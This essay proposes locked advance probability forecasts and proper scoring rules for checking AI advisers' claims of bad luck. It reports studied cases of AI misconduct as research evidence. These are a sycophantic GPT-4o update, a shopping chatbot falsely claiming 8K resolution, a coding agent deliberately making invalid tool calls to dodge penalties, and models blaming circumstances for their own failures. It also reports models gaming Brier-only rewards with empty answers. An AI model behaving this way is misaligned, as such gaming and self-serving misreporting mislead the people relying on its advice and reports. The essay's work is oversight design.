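# Requiring AI advisers to state probabilities in advance so that later claims of bad luck can be checked

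## Why a claim of bad luck is hard to check afterwards

People and companies now act on advice from AI systems, such as which supplier to use, which shares to sell, or which change to make to a program. When the advice turns out badly, there are nearly always two possible explanations. Either the advice was poor, or it was sound and chance spoiled the result. The second explanation is a *claim of bad luck*, and it can't simply be dismissed because it is sometimes true.

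One proposed remedy is the *advance forecast*. Before anyone acts, the adviser (the AI system that makes the recommendation) gives a probability for a defined event, such as delivery by an agreed date. The probability goes into a record that nobody can edit, and an evaluator (a person or program) later compares it with what happened. People judge weather forecasters in much the same way. One dry afternoon is weak evidence against a forecast of 70% rain, but after a year of such forecasts, people can check whether it rained about 70% of the time.

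### One late order

A small manufacturer's AI purchasing adviser might, for example, recommend switching from the usual supplier of steel brackets to a new, cheaper one. The company agrees, and the first order arrives six days late. When the purchasing manager asks what went wrong, the adviser replies that the recommendation was sound but a storm closed the port.

Even if the storm was real, the adviser's recommendation may have been sound or careless. The adviser may have looked up the new supplier's delivery record, found that nine orders in ten arrived on time, and recommended the switch on that basis. Or the record may have shown that four orders in ten arrived late, and the adviser missed it. In either case, the order could arrive late and the adviser could give the same explanation about the port.

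Suppose an order has a 10% chance of arriving late if the advice was good and a 40% chance if it was bad. After one late order, a manager who had thought good and bad advice equally likely should put the chance of bad advice at 80%. A manager who began with 90% confidence in the adviser should put it at only about 31%. The same delivery leaves one manager fairly sure that the advice was bad and the other fairly sure that it was good, and neither has made a mistake. In practice, the manager doesn't have the 10% and 40% figures either, and if the adviser supplies them after the delivery, they are part of the excuse that the manager is trying to check.

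People also misjudge such cases in two well-studied ways. They rate the same decision, made with the same information, differently depending on how it turned out (*outcome bias*), and they think an event was more predictable once they know it happened (*hindsight bias*).

It is easy to see outcome bias where there is none. Baron and Hershey (1988) explain in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* that a decision's result adds no evidence about its quality if the judge has all the decision maker's information. If the judge lacks some of it, a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision, and stronger evidence when the decision maker has a motive to deceive. The manager does not know what the adviser looked up, so marking the adviser down for a late order is not in itself a bias, and pointing out that good decisions can have bad outcomes does not clear the adviser.

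Hindsight bias keeps a manager from reliably working out afterwards what a reasonable probability would have been. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 2003 reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Over 24 such comparisons, learning of an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. They were largely unaware of the shift, and overestimated what they would have known without the answer.

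A program that takes the manager's place can be misled if it reads the adviser's account of events. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain of six AI agents, planted a defect at one step, and asked another model, the auditor, to find that step. In many episodes, no agent's report named the true origin. In those episodes, with one of the two models that played the agents, the auditor found the origin 4.1% of the time from the reports and 60.3% of the time from the raw documents. Deleting the clause in which each agent named a suspect raised the 4.1% to 45.2%. But when the agents had suspected the right step, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. The agents' explanations therefore carried information, but the auditor had no good way to tell when to believe them.

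### How ratings could come to reward an excuse

Excuses can become a problem even if an adviser does not intend to mislead. Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring answers more likely. Companies use user ratings as one source of these scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the model GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down as a reward. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please, and wrote that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

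Users give most such ratings right after the conversation, before they find out whether the advice was good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this timing is harmful because users have to guess how things will turn out, and the adviser's own words shape the guess. Training on these ratings therefore rewards an adviser for raising hopes. The researchers instead collect ratings after a simulated outcome, since waiting for real outcomes is slow and can hurt people. A language model simulates what the user would do and what would follow, and the rater sees the result before giving a score. That result depends on what the user decides to buy and on the product itself, which stays the same however attractively the adviser describes it.

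Liang and colleagues mainly tested a shopping chatbot that could see the features of three products while the customer could not. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered the real value to the customer. One chatbot told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the televisions had it, when neither did. In a comparison with 200 people, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and the one trained on ratings after the outcome earned almost the same rating on the spot, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once the buyers learned whether the product met their needs, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. Regret rates were 64% and 23%. True utility (−1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for no purchase, up to 1 for the cheapest product that meets it) averaged −0.16 and 0.43.

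That is good evidence that late ratings discourage inflated promises. They may do much less to discourage excuses, which the experiment was not designed to test. Customers rated the chatbot after seeing the result, and it had no further turn in which to explain itself. Luck also played little part, because whether a television has 8K resolution is a fixed fact that the chatbot could usually look up.

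Deliveries, by contrast, depend partly on chance, and the purchasing adviser talks to the manager after the late order and before the rating. This leaves room for *framing*, which means describing a result as skill or luck to change how people rate the adviser. Suppose the adviser earns three stars for a message about a closed port and two for admitting that it overlooked a delivery record. Training on those ratings makes messages about closed ports more common, whether or not a closed port did much to cause the delay. A company that does no training but keeps whichever adviser its staff rate highest also selects for framing.

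Models in commercial use have already learned to avoid penalties, though not by claiming bad luck. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding agent that Cursor trains on its users' reactions. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, so the agent learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, which avoided a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both behaviors and changed the reward. The same incentive to avoid penalties could teach a model to blame bad luck for its failures.

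### Where AI agents put the blame

*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on excuses. Actor-observer asymmetry is people's tendency to blame circumstances for their own failures and character for other people's. To look for it in language models, the researchers had GPT-5.1 write 200 accounts of failures with two defensible causes, one inside the agent that did the work and one outside it. In one example, an agent is asked to "clean up" some code and removes the unused parts. The failure could be blamed on the vague request or on the agent for not asking what it meant. Each model judged every failure twice, once when told that the work was its own and once when told that another agent had done it, and had to choose either the inside or the outside cause each time.

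Half of the accounts involved two AI agents. In 23% to 31% of the failures in these accounts, the six models blamed an outside cause when the failure was their own but blamed the agent when the failure was the other agent's. They did the reverse in only 3% to 10%. GPT-5.1 chose an outside cause for 55 of the 100 failures when they were its own and for 35 when they were the other agent's. The text was the same both times, so the role alone must account for the difference.

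The other half involved a human user, and the results are more reassuring. The lean towards self-excuse ranged from 5% to 29%, and the models mostly blamed the agent in both roles, GPT-5.1 in 94% of cases. The purchasing manager is also a human user, but the data can't settle whether these results are the better guide to that case. The outside cause in these accounts was typically the user's own unclear request, and blaming a storm is easier than blaming the customer.

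 Whether models would blame a storm as rarely as they blame a customer remains an open question.

These results show a tendency that comes with the role rather than a learned strategy, since nobody rated the answers or rewarded the models for blaming circumstances. Li and colleagues also wrote the failures to have no right answer, so a model that blamed circumstances was not necessarily wrong.

Other studies suggest that language models have at most a weak tendency to take more credit for success than blame for failure. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents played a foraging game together in which a predator sometimes struck by chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents claimed 0.031 more credit for shared successes than blame for shared failures, compared with a gap of 0.081 among human players. All the agents ran on one model, Llama-3.3-70B.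 *Talent or Luck?* (2025) found that language models tend to attribute success to effort or ability and failure to luck or difficulty, but the models were explaining other people's results, not their own.

Such gaps can come from an agent's position rather than from self-excuse, as they did in Arslan's supply chain. In one set-up, the agents traced a fault correctly 6.1% of the time when it began in their own company and 37.2% when it began in another. An agent at the step where the fault enters sees it in the incoming material and so looks upstream. The gap disappeared once Arslan compared agents at the same positions.

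### Putting the forecast first

The case for advance forecasts does not depend on AI advisers being habitual excuse-makers. An honest adviser with real bad luck has the same problem as a careless one, since the manager cannot tell them apart. The scheme has four steps:

1. **State.** Before the company orders, the adviser gives a probability for a defined event: 80% that the full order reaches the warehouse by 14 March.
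2. **Record.** A system outside the adviser's control stores the forecast with the time, and nobody can change it.
3. **Settle.** After 14 March, the evaluator applies a rule that the company chose in advance. The warehouse log shows the order arriving on 20 March, so the event did not happen. The storm makes no difference to this.
4. **Score.** A formula turns the forecast and the result into a number, which joins the numbers from earlier orders. The choice of formula matters, because some formulas reward honest probabilities and others reward exaggeration.

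In Baron and Hershey's terms, the first two steps give the judge information that only the adviser had, before the result can influence it. The late order is still ambiguous, because an 80% chance of arriving on time implies two late orders in ten, and this may be one of them. But the adviser has now stated how often bad luck should occur, and the evaluator can check that rate over many orders.

Calibration and discrimination both matter when judging the record. *Calibration* means that stated probabilities match how often events happen, so about 80% of the events given 80% happen. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases that succeed than to cases that fail. In the invented figures below, three advisers each have 20 orders, 14 of which arrive on time.

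| Adviser | Forecast of on-time delivery | Orders | On time | Share on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| B | 90% | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| B | 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| C | 99% | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| C | 80% | 10 | 5 | 50% |

Adviser A is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because it gives every order the same probability. Adviser B has both calibration and discrimination. Adviser C sorts the orders exactly as well as B but is too optimistic. Its forecasts imply about two late orders, and six arrive late. If C blames chance for all six, the record is evidence against that claim, although 20 orders is a short record and real figures would never line up this neatly. Adviser A can blame chance for its six late orders, and the frequencies will be consistent with that claim, but its forecasts never indicated which orders were more likely to be late.

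## Writing a forecast that can be checked later

A purchasing adviser that can choose its own wording might write that "this supplier should probably work out". Almost any result fits that sentence. If the brackets arrive late, the adviser can reply that the supplier did work out in the end, or that "probably" never meant "certainly".

A checkable forecast has five parts: an event, a deadline, a source and a person to settle it, a probability, and the conditions that make it void, so that nobody scores it. A good test of the wording is whether two strangers, given the forecast and the company's records, would settle it the same way without asking anyone what it meant.

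### From a remark to a forecast

The first phrase to replace is "work out", which could mean that the brackets arrive, that they fit, that they save money, or that the company still buys from this supplier a year later. An adviser that leaves success undefined can later pick whichever meaning came true. The company mainly needs the brackets, so the event becomes "the supplier delivers all 5,000 brackets". If quality matters too, it should get its own forecast, because "a satisfactory delivery" would again leave room to argue about what counts as satisfactory.

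A forecast that a supplier will deliver can never be proved wrong without a deadline, because the supplier may still deliver later. "By 17:00 on 14 March" is a better deadline than "by 14 March", which leaves it unclear whether a lorry that arrives that evening, after the warehouse has shut, is on time.

The supplier's tracking page might show "delivered" when the boxes are at the wrong depot. The company therefore names its own warehouse log as the source, and asks the stock controller, who had no part in choosing the supplier, to read it. Whoever wrote the rule will still not have foreseen some cases, and an adviser that helps to settle them gets another chance to frame the result. Intelligence agencies face a harsher version of this problem, because critics blame them both for false alarms and for missed threats. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*,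 argue that political opponents can escape these blame games by agreeing on transparent measures of performance. It is easiest for them to agree on those measures before anyone knows the result.

"Probably" becomes 80%, for reasons explained below. The forecast also needs at least one void condition, because a supplier can't deliver an order that the company has cancelled. But broad exceptions can easily excuse almost any miss. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent described how his fellow CIA analysts handled questions they could not answer. They wrote that something would probably continue "but only if" certain conditions held, and never estimated how likely those conditions were. "Provided there are no unusual disruptions" would do the same for the purchasing adviser, since nearly every late order involves some disruption. The remaining 20% already covers storms, strikes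 and bankruptcies.

Leaving cancelled orders out of the scoring can penalize an honest adviser. Suppose 80 of 100 orders would arrive on time, and the company cancels 10 of the other 20 after hearing of trouble with them. If those 10 are left out, 80 of the remaining 90 arrive on time, or 89%, so an adviser that honestly wrote 80% scores worse than one that wrote 89%. Medical statisticians have a similar difficulty with patients who leave a study early. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which deals with forecasts of whether AI agents will succeed at their tasks, reviews the statistical work on this problem. It reports that some common measures stop rewarding honest forecasts when observations end early, though researchers have adapted at least one scoring formula so that it still does. A company can use a cruder fix and count a cancellation as a failure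 if it cancelled because it expected a late delivery. This will occasionally penalize the adviser for an order that would have arrived on time.

The remark has now become:

> There is an 80% probability that the warehouse log will show all 5,000 brackets of order 2207 received by 17:00 on 14 March. The stock controller will settle this on 15 March from the log, or from the carrier's signed delivery note if the log has no entry. If the company cancels the order because it expects a late delivery, the event counts as not having happened. If the company cancels or changes the order for any other reason, the forecast is void.

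The two strangers can test the forecast on some hard cases. The event did not happen if only 4,990 brackets arrive by the deadline, or if all 5,000 arrive too late, at 18:00.

### What "probably" means to different readers

A forecast should give a percentage because people can attach very different odds to words like "probably". In 1951, an official US estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility", and the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds the analysts had in mind. Kent had meant about a 65% chance of an attack, but the planning staff had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Some of them could therefore have claimed to be right whatever happened.

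A similar phrase did more damage ten years later, when the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of ultimate success" (Friedman 2019, *War and Chance*). The officer who wrote the report later said that the chiefs put the odds at about three in ten and that the phrase was a warning. The head of the Marine Corps took it to mean that the plan should work, and Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed the plan.

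Kent's remedy was a table that assigned probabilities to a few phrases, such as about 75% for "probable" and about 93% for "almost certain", each with a margin. US intelligence agencies now have a similar official table. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested whether readers follow it. They showed 924 people sentences from intelligence reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and asked for their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writer meant.

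| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 59% |
| Words with a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Words with numbers on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Words with numbers in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people with a link clicked it, so a company that issues a glossary but lets its adviser keep writing "likely" should expect little improvement.

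The average probability that readers assign to a word also differs between groups. When Wintle and colleagues asked about the words on their own, "unlikely" averaged 22% and "likely" 75%. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports averages of 48% and 63% for the same words among online participants who read them in an investment scenario. An average of 48% for "unlikely" is odd enough that some participants may have misread the question, but managers can also misread an adviser's forecast.

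*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's survey accompanying Kent's article, found general agreement about the meaning of "probable" and much disagreement about other such expressions. Even so, an adviser could fairly use "probably" for a chance of 60% or 85%. Over 20 orders, that would mean expecting anywhere from 12 to 17 on-time deliveries, so the adviser could say that any total in that range was about what it expected.

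### How readers treat a forecaster who turns out wrong

Experiments suggest that stating a numerical probability does not increase the blame an adviser receives, and sometimes reduces it.

In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark had 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast about whether lava would travel 3.5 km. Some read that this was "unlikely", some that it had a "20% likelihood", and others read both expressions, with either the word or the number first. After participants learned that the lava had gone further than 3.5 km, their ratings of the volcanologist's trustworthiness and expertise fell in every group, most for the word alone and least for the number alone. Ratings fell significantly more for "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than for the number alone. In further experiments about floods and forest fires, forecasters lost about as much credibility when they gave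 a range of 10–30% as when they gave 20%.

Jenkins and colleagues suggest that "unlikely" draws people's attention to the event not happening, so the forecast looks simply wrong if it does happen. The *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports a similar finding, that people mostly associate "unlikely" with outcomes that never happen rather than with those that happen one time in five.

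Collins and Mandel showed that the advantage of numbers is narrower than this suggests. Their participants, 258 in one experiment and 601 in another, imagined following a financial adviser's forecast about a stock and ending the year richer or poorer. When the adviser gave the stock a low chance of rising and it rose, a number preserved more of the adviser's credibility than "unlikely" did, by 0.96 and 0.80 standard deviations in the two experiments. When the stock did not rise, "unlikely" preserved more, by 0.80 and 0.46. When the forecast was high ("likely", 70% or 75%), the choice of words or numbers made no detectable difference, whether or not the stock rose. The purchasing adviser's 80% is also a high forecast, so a company can demand the number without making its adviser look worse.

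The same researchers also found that participants rated the adviser mainly by whether the recommendation they inferred from the forecast turned out to be right. After the researchers controlled for this, the size of the forecast's error was almost uncorrelated with the adviser's credibility (0.04 for numerical forecasts and −0.03 for verbal ones). Each participant judged only one imaginary forecast and had no track record to consult. But if managers behave similarly, their ratings after each delivery can't replace scoring the forecasts, because they will mark down even a well-calibrated adviser for every late order.

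### When one number claims too much

Kent called the people in his office who objected to precise forecasts the "poets", and one of them accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision". They had a point, because a probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. An adviser that has seen three deliveries from a supplier and one that has seen 300 may both write 80%. People's intuitive probabilities also tend to be overconfident, according to the review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022), so a number may make a guess look more reliable than it is.

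In 2011, President Obama's advisers gave estimates from 30% to 95% for the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that, for deciding what to do, a range always implies a single number. They give the example of two urns that look the same, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. Someone who picks an urn blindly and draws a marble has a 60% chance of drawing red. Acting as if the chance were lower means giving the 40% urn more weight than the 80% urn for no reason.

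The 60% doesn't show how easily the estimate could change, and Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend that analysts report that separately. The purchasing adviser could write "80%, but a call to two of the supplier's other customers could move this to between 65% and 90%". The manager then knows the call may be worth making, and the evaluator still has one number to score.

They report that Obama settled on odds of about fifty-fifty, but *The Point Of Probabilities* disputes this, citing the complaint about disguised uncertainty. A company can check its adviser without settling that dispute. It needs a figure that the adviser cannot reinterpret after the delivery, even if 80% is not the one correct probability.

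There is also evidence that vague wording loses information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts of world events to the categories that common verbal expressions imply, and found that this consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, note that hardly anyone had rigorously tested the worry that precise numbers mislead the people who use them. *War and Chance* reports that explicit probabilities made decision makers more cautious about putting lives and resources at risk.

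Ranges such as 60–80% are much harder to check than single probabilities, though an unsure adviser might prefer to state them and a designer might want to allow them. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines range forecasts as calibrated if the number of events that happened lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. An adviser that writes "50–90%" for each of 20 orders passes this test if 10 to 18 of them arrive on time. An adviser that always writes "0–100%" passes whatever happens, so it never has to explain a failure.

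*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves that no fixed scoring formula can make the honest range the strictly best report for every forecaster, so such a formula cannot be relied on to penalize needlessly wide ranges. Part of the reason is that the formula must also work for an adviser that has no idea whether the order will be late, and whose honest range is therefore 0–100%. For that range to be the adviser's best report, its expected score must be at least as good as any other report's under every probability in the range. Those probabilities include 0% and 100%, so the range must score at least as well as any other report whether the order is late or on time. An adviser that firmly believes 80% can then also report 0–100% without lowering its expected score.

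Singh and colleagues find a way round this. The user pays the adviser a share of whatever the user gains by acting on the forecast. After receiving the range, the user randomly picks a method for turning it into one number, so given 60–80%, the user might act on 62% or 77%. The adviser knows the odds of each method but not which one the user will draw. If the adviser widens the range to 0–100%, the user may act on 5%, and the adviser shares the cost of that bad decision. The scheme needs a user whose best action changes with small changes in the probability. A manager who can only order or not order would probably do the same at 80% as at 85%, so the adviser's share would be the same too. For most companies, one number with a note on what could change it is more practical.

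### Putting probabilities on the causes

When an adviser gives each order an 80% chance of arriving on time, it predicts how often orders will be late but not why. If one order in five is late and the adviser blames the port every time, its forecasts are still perfectly calibrated, whether or not the port was at fault. To check an excuse that names a cause, the evaluator needs a separate forecast of that cause, made at the same time as the delivery forecast and with its own rule for deciding whether it came true.

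Suppose the company has the adviser divide its 20% chance of lateness among four causes. For each late order, the stock controller goes down this list and stops at the first description that fits:

1. **Adviser's own error.** The purchase order contains a mistake that could delay delivery and that documents in the adviser's file contradict, such as a wrong address.
2. **Supplier default.** The goods left the factory after the agreed dispatch date.
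3. **Port closure.** The port authority's notices show that the port was shut for at least a day while the goods were waiting there.
4. **Other.**

After 100 orders, the invented record might look like this:

| Cause of lateness | Forecast for each order | Late orders expected | Late orders recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's own error | 2% | 2 | 9 |
| Supplier default | 8% | 8 | 7 |
| Port closure | 5% | 5 | 3 |
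| Other | 5% | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 20% | 20 | 20 |

Exactly 20 orders were late, as forecast, so someone who checked only the probability of success would find nothing wrong. But the adviser's own mistakes caused nine of the late orders, not the two forecast. If it blamed the port for 12 of the 20, at least nine of those explanations conflict with the record.

The rules can also help with a single order. In the case of the late brackets, the port authority's notices may confirm that a storm closed the port on 8 and 9 March, while the carrier's scans show that the brackets left the factory late and did not reach the port until 12 March. The adviser would then have told the truth about the storm, but the storm would not have caused the delay.

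An adviser could prepare an excuse in advance by stating a 15% chance of delay from a port closure instead of 5%. But it would then be predicting 15 such delays in 100 orders, and the record shows three. A manager who sees a 15% risk of delay at the port may also choose another route or order a week sooner.

The method has weak points. The order of the list is a choice. This one puts the adviser's errors first, so a delayed order with a wrong address counts as an error even if there was also a storm, which will sometimes be hard on the adviser. Adviser error also takes the most work to establish, since a person has to compare the purchase order with the information the adviser had. One storm can delay five orders at once, so five port delays may be a single instance of bad luck. And if the adviser gives a cause a probability of 1% or less, 100 orders are far too few to check the figure.

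### Locking the record

The forecast record and the clock that timestamps it have to stay outside the adviser's control. If the adviser's vendor keeps the record, the company should keep a copy too.

If new information justifies a new forecast, the adviser adds an entry and leaves the old one in place. The company decides beforehand which entry counts, and the natural choice is the last one before it places the order. Otherwise an adviser could write 80% in the morning and 40% after a storm warning in the afternoon, and later cite whichever figure looks better. The record should also include the recommendation and the documents the adviser had read, because without them the stock controller can't determine whether it made an error.

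A forecast record can mislead, even if nobody alters it, when an adviser gives forecasts for only some of its recommendations. Suppose an adviser makes 50 recommendations and forecasts a 90% chance of on-time delivery for 20 of them, all involving suppliers the company has used for years. Of these 20 orders, 18 arrive on time. The other 30 recommendations have no forecast, and 12 of those orders arrive late. The adviser's recorded forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but it can still blame all 12 late orders on bad luck.

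The adviser should not choose which recommendations get a forecast. The simplest way to ensure this is an ordering system that rejects any order without a forecast. If that is too much work, the company can require forecasts for a random sample of recommendations, drawn after the adviser has committed to them and before anyone acts on them. The company should also choose the event to be forecast. Otherwise the adviser could pick a near-certain event that doesn't test the recommendation, such as the supplier confirming the order by email, and forecast it with 99% confidence.

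A purchasing adviser should state a probability even when it has almost nothing to go on, because permission to abstain would let it leave out the hard cases again. Kent complained that convention did not allow analysts to write that something was impossible to estimate, but that convention is useful here. When the adviser knows nothing about a supplier, it can give the share of the company's past orders from new suppliers that arrived on time, and the evaluator can score that figure like any other.

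## Choosing a reward for the forecast and the result

Once the stock controller has settled the forecast for order 2207, the company needs a formula that turns the forecast and the result into a score. It may use the scores to train its adviser or to choose among several advisers. It must choose the formula carefully, because some formulas favor false forecasts and others favor deliberate failure.

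### Scores that favor honest probabilities

A simple formula would give the adviser a reward equal to the probability it gave to whatever happened, so a forecast of 80% would receive 0.8 for an on-time order and 0.2 for a late one. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) uses a weather forecaster to show that this formula encourages exaggerated confidence. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain expects a reward of 0.54 for reporting those probabilities and 0.70 for claiming that sun is certain. Similarly, if the purchasing adviser believed an order had an 80% chance of arriving on time, it would expect 0.68 for saying 80% and 0.80 for saying 100%.

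A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that gives a forecaster its best expected score when it states the probability it believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, so lower scores are better. An 80% forecast that an order will be on time scores 0.2² = 0.04 if the order is on time and 0.8² = 0.64 if it is late.

The proof takes one line of algebra. Let p be the chance of success that the adviser believes in, and q the chance it states. With probability p the order is on time and the score is (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it is late and the score is q². The average is

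> p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The adviser's forecast does not affect the last term, and (q − p)² is smallest, at zero, when q equals p. A false forecast raises the expected penalty by the square of the misstatement.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the adviser gave to what happened, and a higher score is better. Its average is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which rises as q increases to p and falls as q increases further, so the log score is also proper. The table shows both scores for an adviser that believes the chance is 80%.

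| Stated chance | Brier, on time | Brier, late | Brier, average | Log, on time | Log, late | Log, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.200 | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.592 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.160 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.500 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.170 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.545 |
| 99% | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.196 | −0.01 | −4.61 | −0.929 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.200 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

The two rules differ most when a very confident forecast is wrong. If an order is late, the Brier score penalizes an adviser that stated 100% hardly more than one that stated 99%. Under the log score, the penalty for stating 100% is infinite, so one late order would outweigh years of good forecasts. Neyman recommends the log score where the difference between a very low and an extremely low probability matters. The Brier score is more practical for ordinary deliveries, and it has a bigger advantage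 when the reward also depends on whether the order arrives.

Neither rule penalizes small misstatements much. Stating 75% instead of 80% raises the average Brier score by only 0.0025 per order, so even a slight incentive to misstate forecasts may outweigh the penalty.

### How blame leads to low forecasts

Ordinary blame gives an adviser a reason to understate its confidence, even though it may seem fair to punish an adviser more when it promised more. Suppose the manager says nothing about orders that arrive on time and punishes each late one in proportion to the confidence the adviser had expressed. If the adviser forecasts a probability q of on-time delivery, the penalty is q when the order is late and zero otherwise. An adviser that believes the probability is p therefore expects a penalty of q(1 − p). If it believes the chance is 80%, its expected penalty is 0.16 for an honest forecast,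 0.10 for a forecast of 50% and zero for a forecast of 0%. A forecast of 0% minimises the expected penalty for every supplier, however good, and also lets the adviser say that it warned everyone if the order is late.

In practice, a company wouldn't place an order that its adviser expects to fail. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) points out that companies use forecasts to make decisions, so an adviser may overstate the chance of success to get its advice accepted. The prospect of blame for a failure still pushes the adviser to understate that chance.

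Making the penalty steeper doesn't help. If the manager sets a penalty of q² for each late order, the adviser's expected penalty is (1 − p)q², which is still lowest when q = 0. The Brier score also gives a penalty of q² for a late order, but it gives a penalty of (1 − q)² for an on-time one, so a needlessly low forecast raises the expected penalty. A company that checks forecasts only after something goes wrong is therefore using an improper rule, even if it applies the Brier formula correctly to every failure.

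Adding a proper score doesn't help much either if the blame stays in place. Suppose the adviser's penalty is its Brier score on every order, plus q on late ones. The forecast that minimizes its expected penalty is then p − (1 − p)/2, or zero if that is negative. An adviser that believes the chance of on-time delivery is 80% states 70%, one that believes it is 50% states 25%, and one that believes it is a third or less states zero. A flat penalty for every late order doesn't distort the forecast this way, because it is the same whatever the adviser forecast.

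Soviet factories had a similar problem, though their managers forecast quantities, not probabilities. Under the old system a manager earned a bonus for meeting a target, and so tried to convince the planners that the factory could make very little. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) analyzes a reform that let factories choose their own targets and paid more for higher ones. Suppose a factory earns 10 roubles for each tonne in its target, plus 7 for each tonne above it, and loses 13 for each tonne it falls short. A factory that can make 100 tonnes gets 1,000 roubles if it sets its target at 100, but only 940 if it sets it at 80 (800 + 140) or 120 (1,200 − 260).

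Another tonne earns the factory at least 7 roubles whatever the target, so the factory has no reason to stop once it has met a low target. But Weitzman points out that a factory may still hold back if planners consider this year's output when they set the terms for later years. An adviser would have the same reason to hold back if the company demanded more of it after each good quarter.

### Why the forecast cannot be the only thing scored

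If a supplier has probability p of delivering on time, an honest adviser's average Brier score is p(1 − p). That is 0.16 for a supplier with an 80% chance, 0.25 for one with a 50% chance, and zero, a perfect score, for one that is certain to be late. If the adviser chooses the supplier and the company rewards only the forecast, the adviser can earn the highest reward by recommending a supplier that is certain to be late and forecasting 0%.

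*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives a general version of this example. In it, the best available action could lead to any of several outcomes with equal probability, and a second action always leads to the same bad outcome. An expert rewarded by the Brier score recommends the second action because its outcome is easier to predict.

A language model rewarded only for the accuracy of its forecasts can learn to give wrong answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) took a model already trained to answer questions correctly and trained it further with the Brier score as its only reward. The model began to give empty or trivial answers with a stated confidence of 0. Its accuracy fell to 0%, while its Brier score was perfect. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin et al., 2026) trained a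 smaller model on four sets of mathematics and reading questions. With either the Brier score or the log score as the only reward, the model answered fewer than one question in a thousand correctly.

### Adding a reward for success

Damani and colleagues' remedy, which they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), is to pay for the success as well. With Y equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the reward is

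> Y − (q − Y)²

The reward is 2q − q² for a success and −q² for a failure, where q is the forecast probability of success. An adviser that forecasts an 80% chance that an order will be on time gets 0.96 if it is on time and −0.64 if it is late.

It isn't obvious that adding the two parts is safe, since an adviser might still give up some chance of success to get a better Brier score. Damani and colleagues prove that it has no reason to. Their theorem has two parts:

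1. Whatever the adviser recommends, it gets its highest expected reward by stating the true chance of success.
2. Among recommendations with honest forecasts, the one most likely to succeed has the highest expected reward.

Both parts follow from the earlier algebra. The average value of Y is p, so the expected reward is p minus the average Brier score:

> p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

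The forecast q appears only in the second term, which is zero when q equals the chance of success, p. An honest adviser's expected reward is therefore p², which rises with the chance of success. It is 0.64 with a supplier that is 80% likely to deliver on time, 0.36 with one that is 60% likely to, and 0 with one that is certain to fail. Lying about the 60% supplier can't make up the difference, because any false forecast lowers the expected reward below 0.36.

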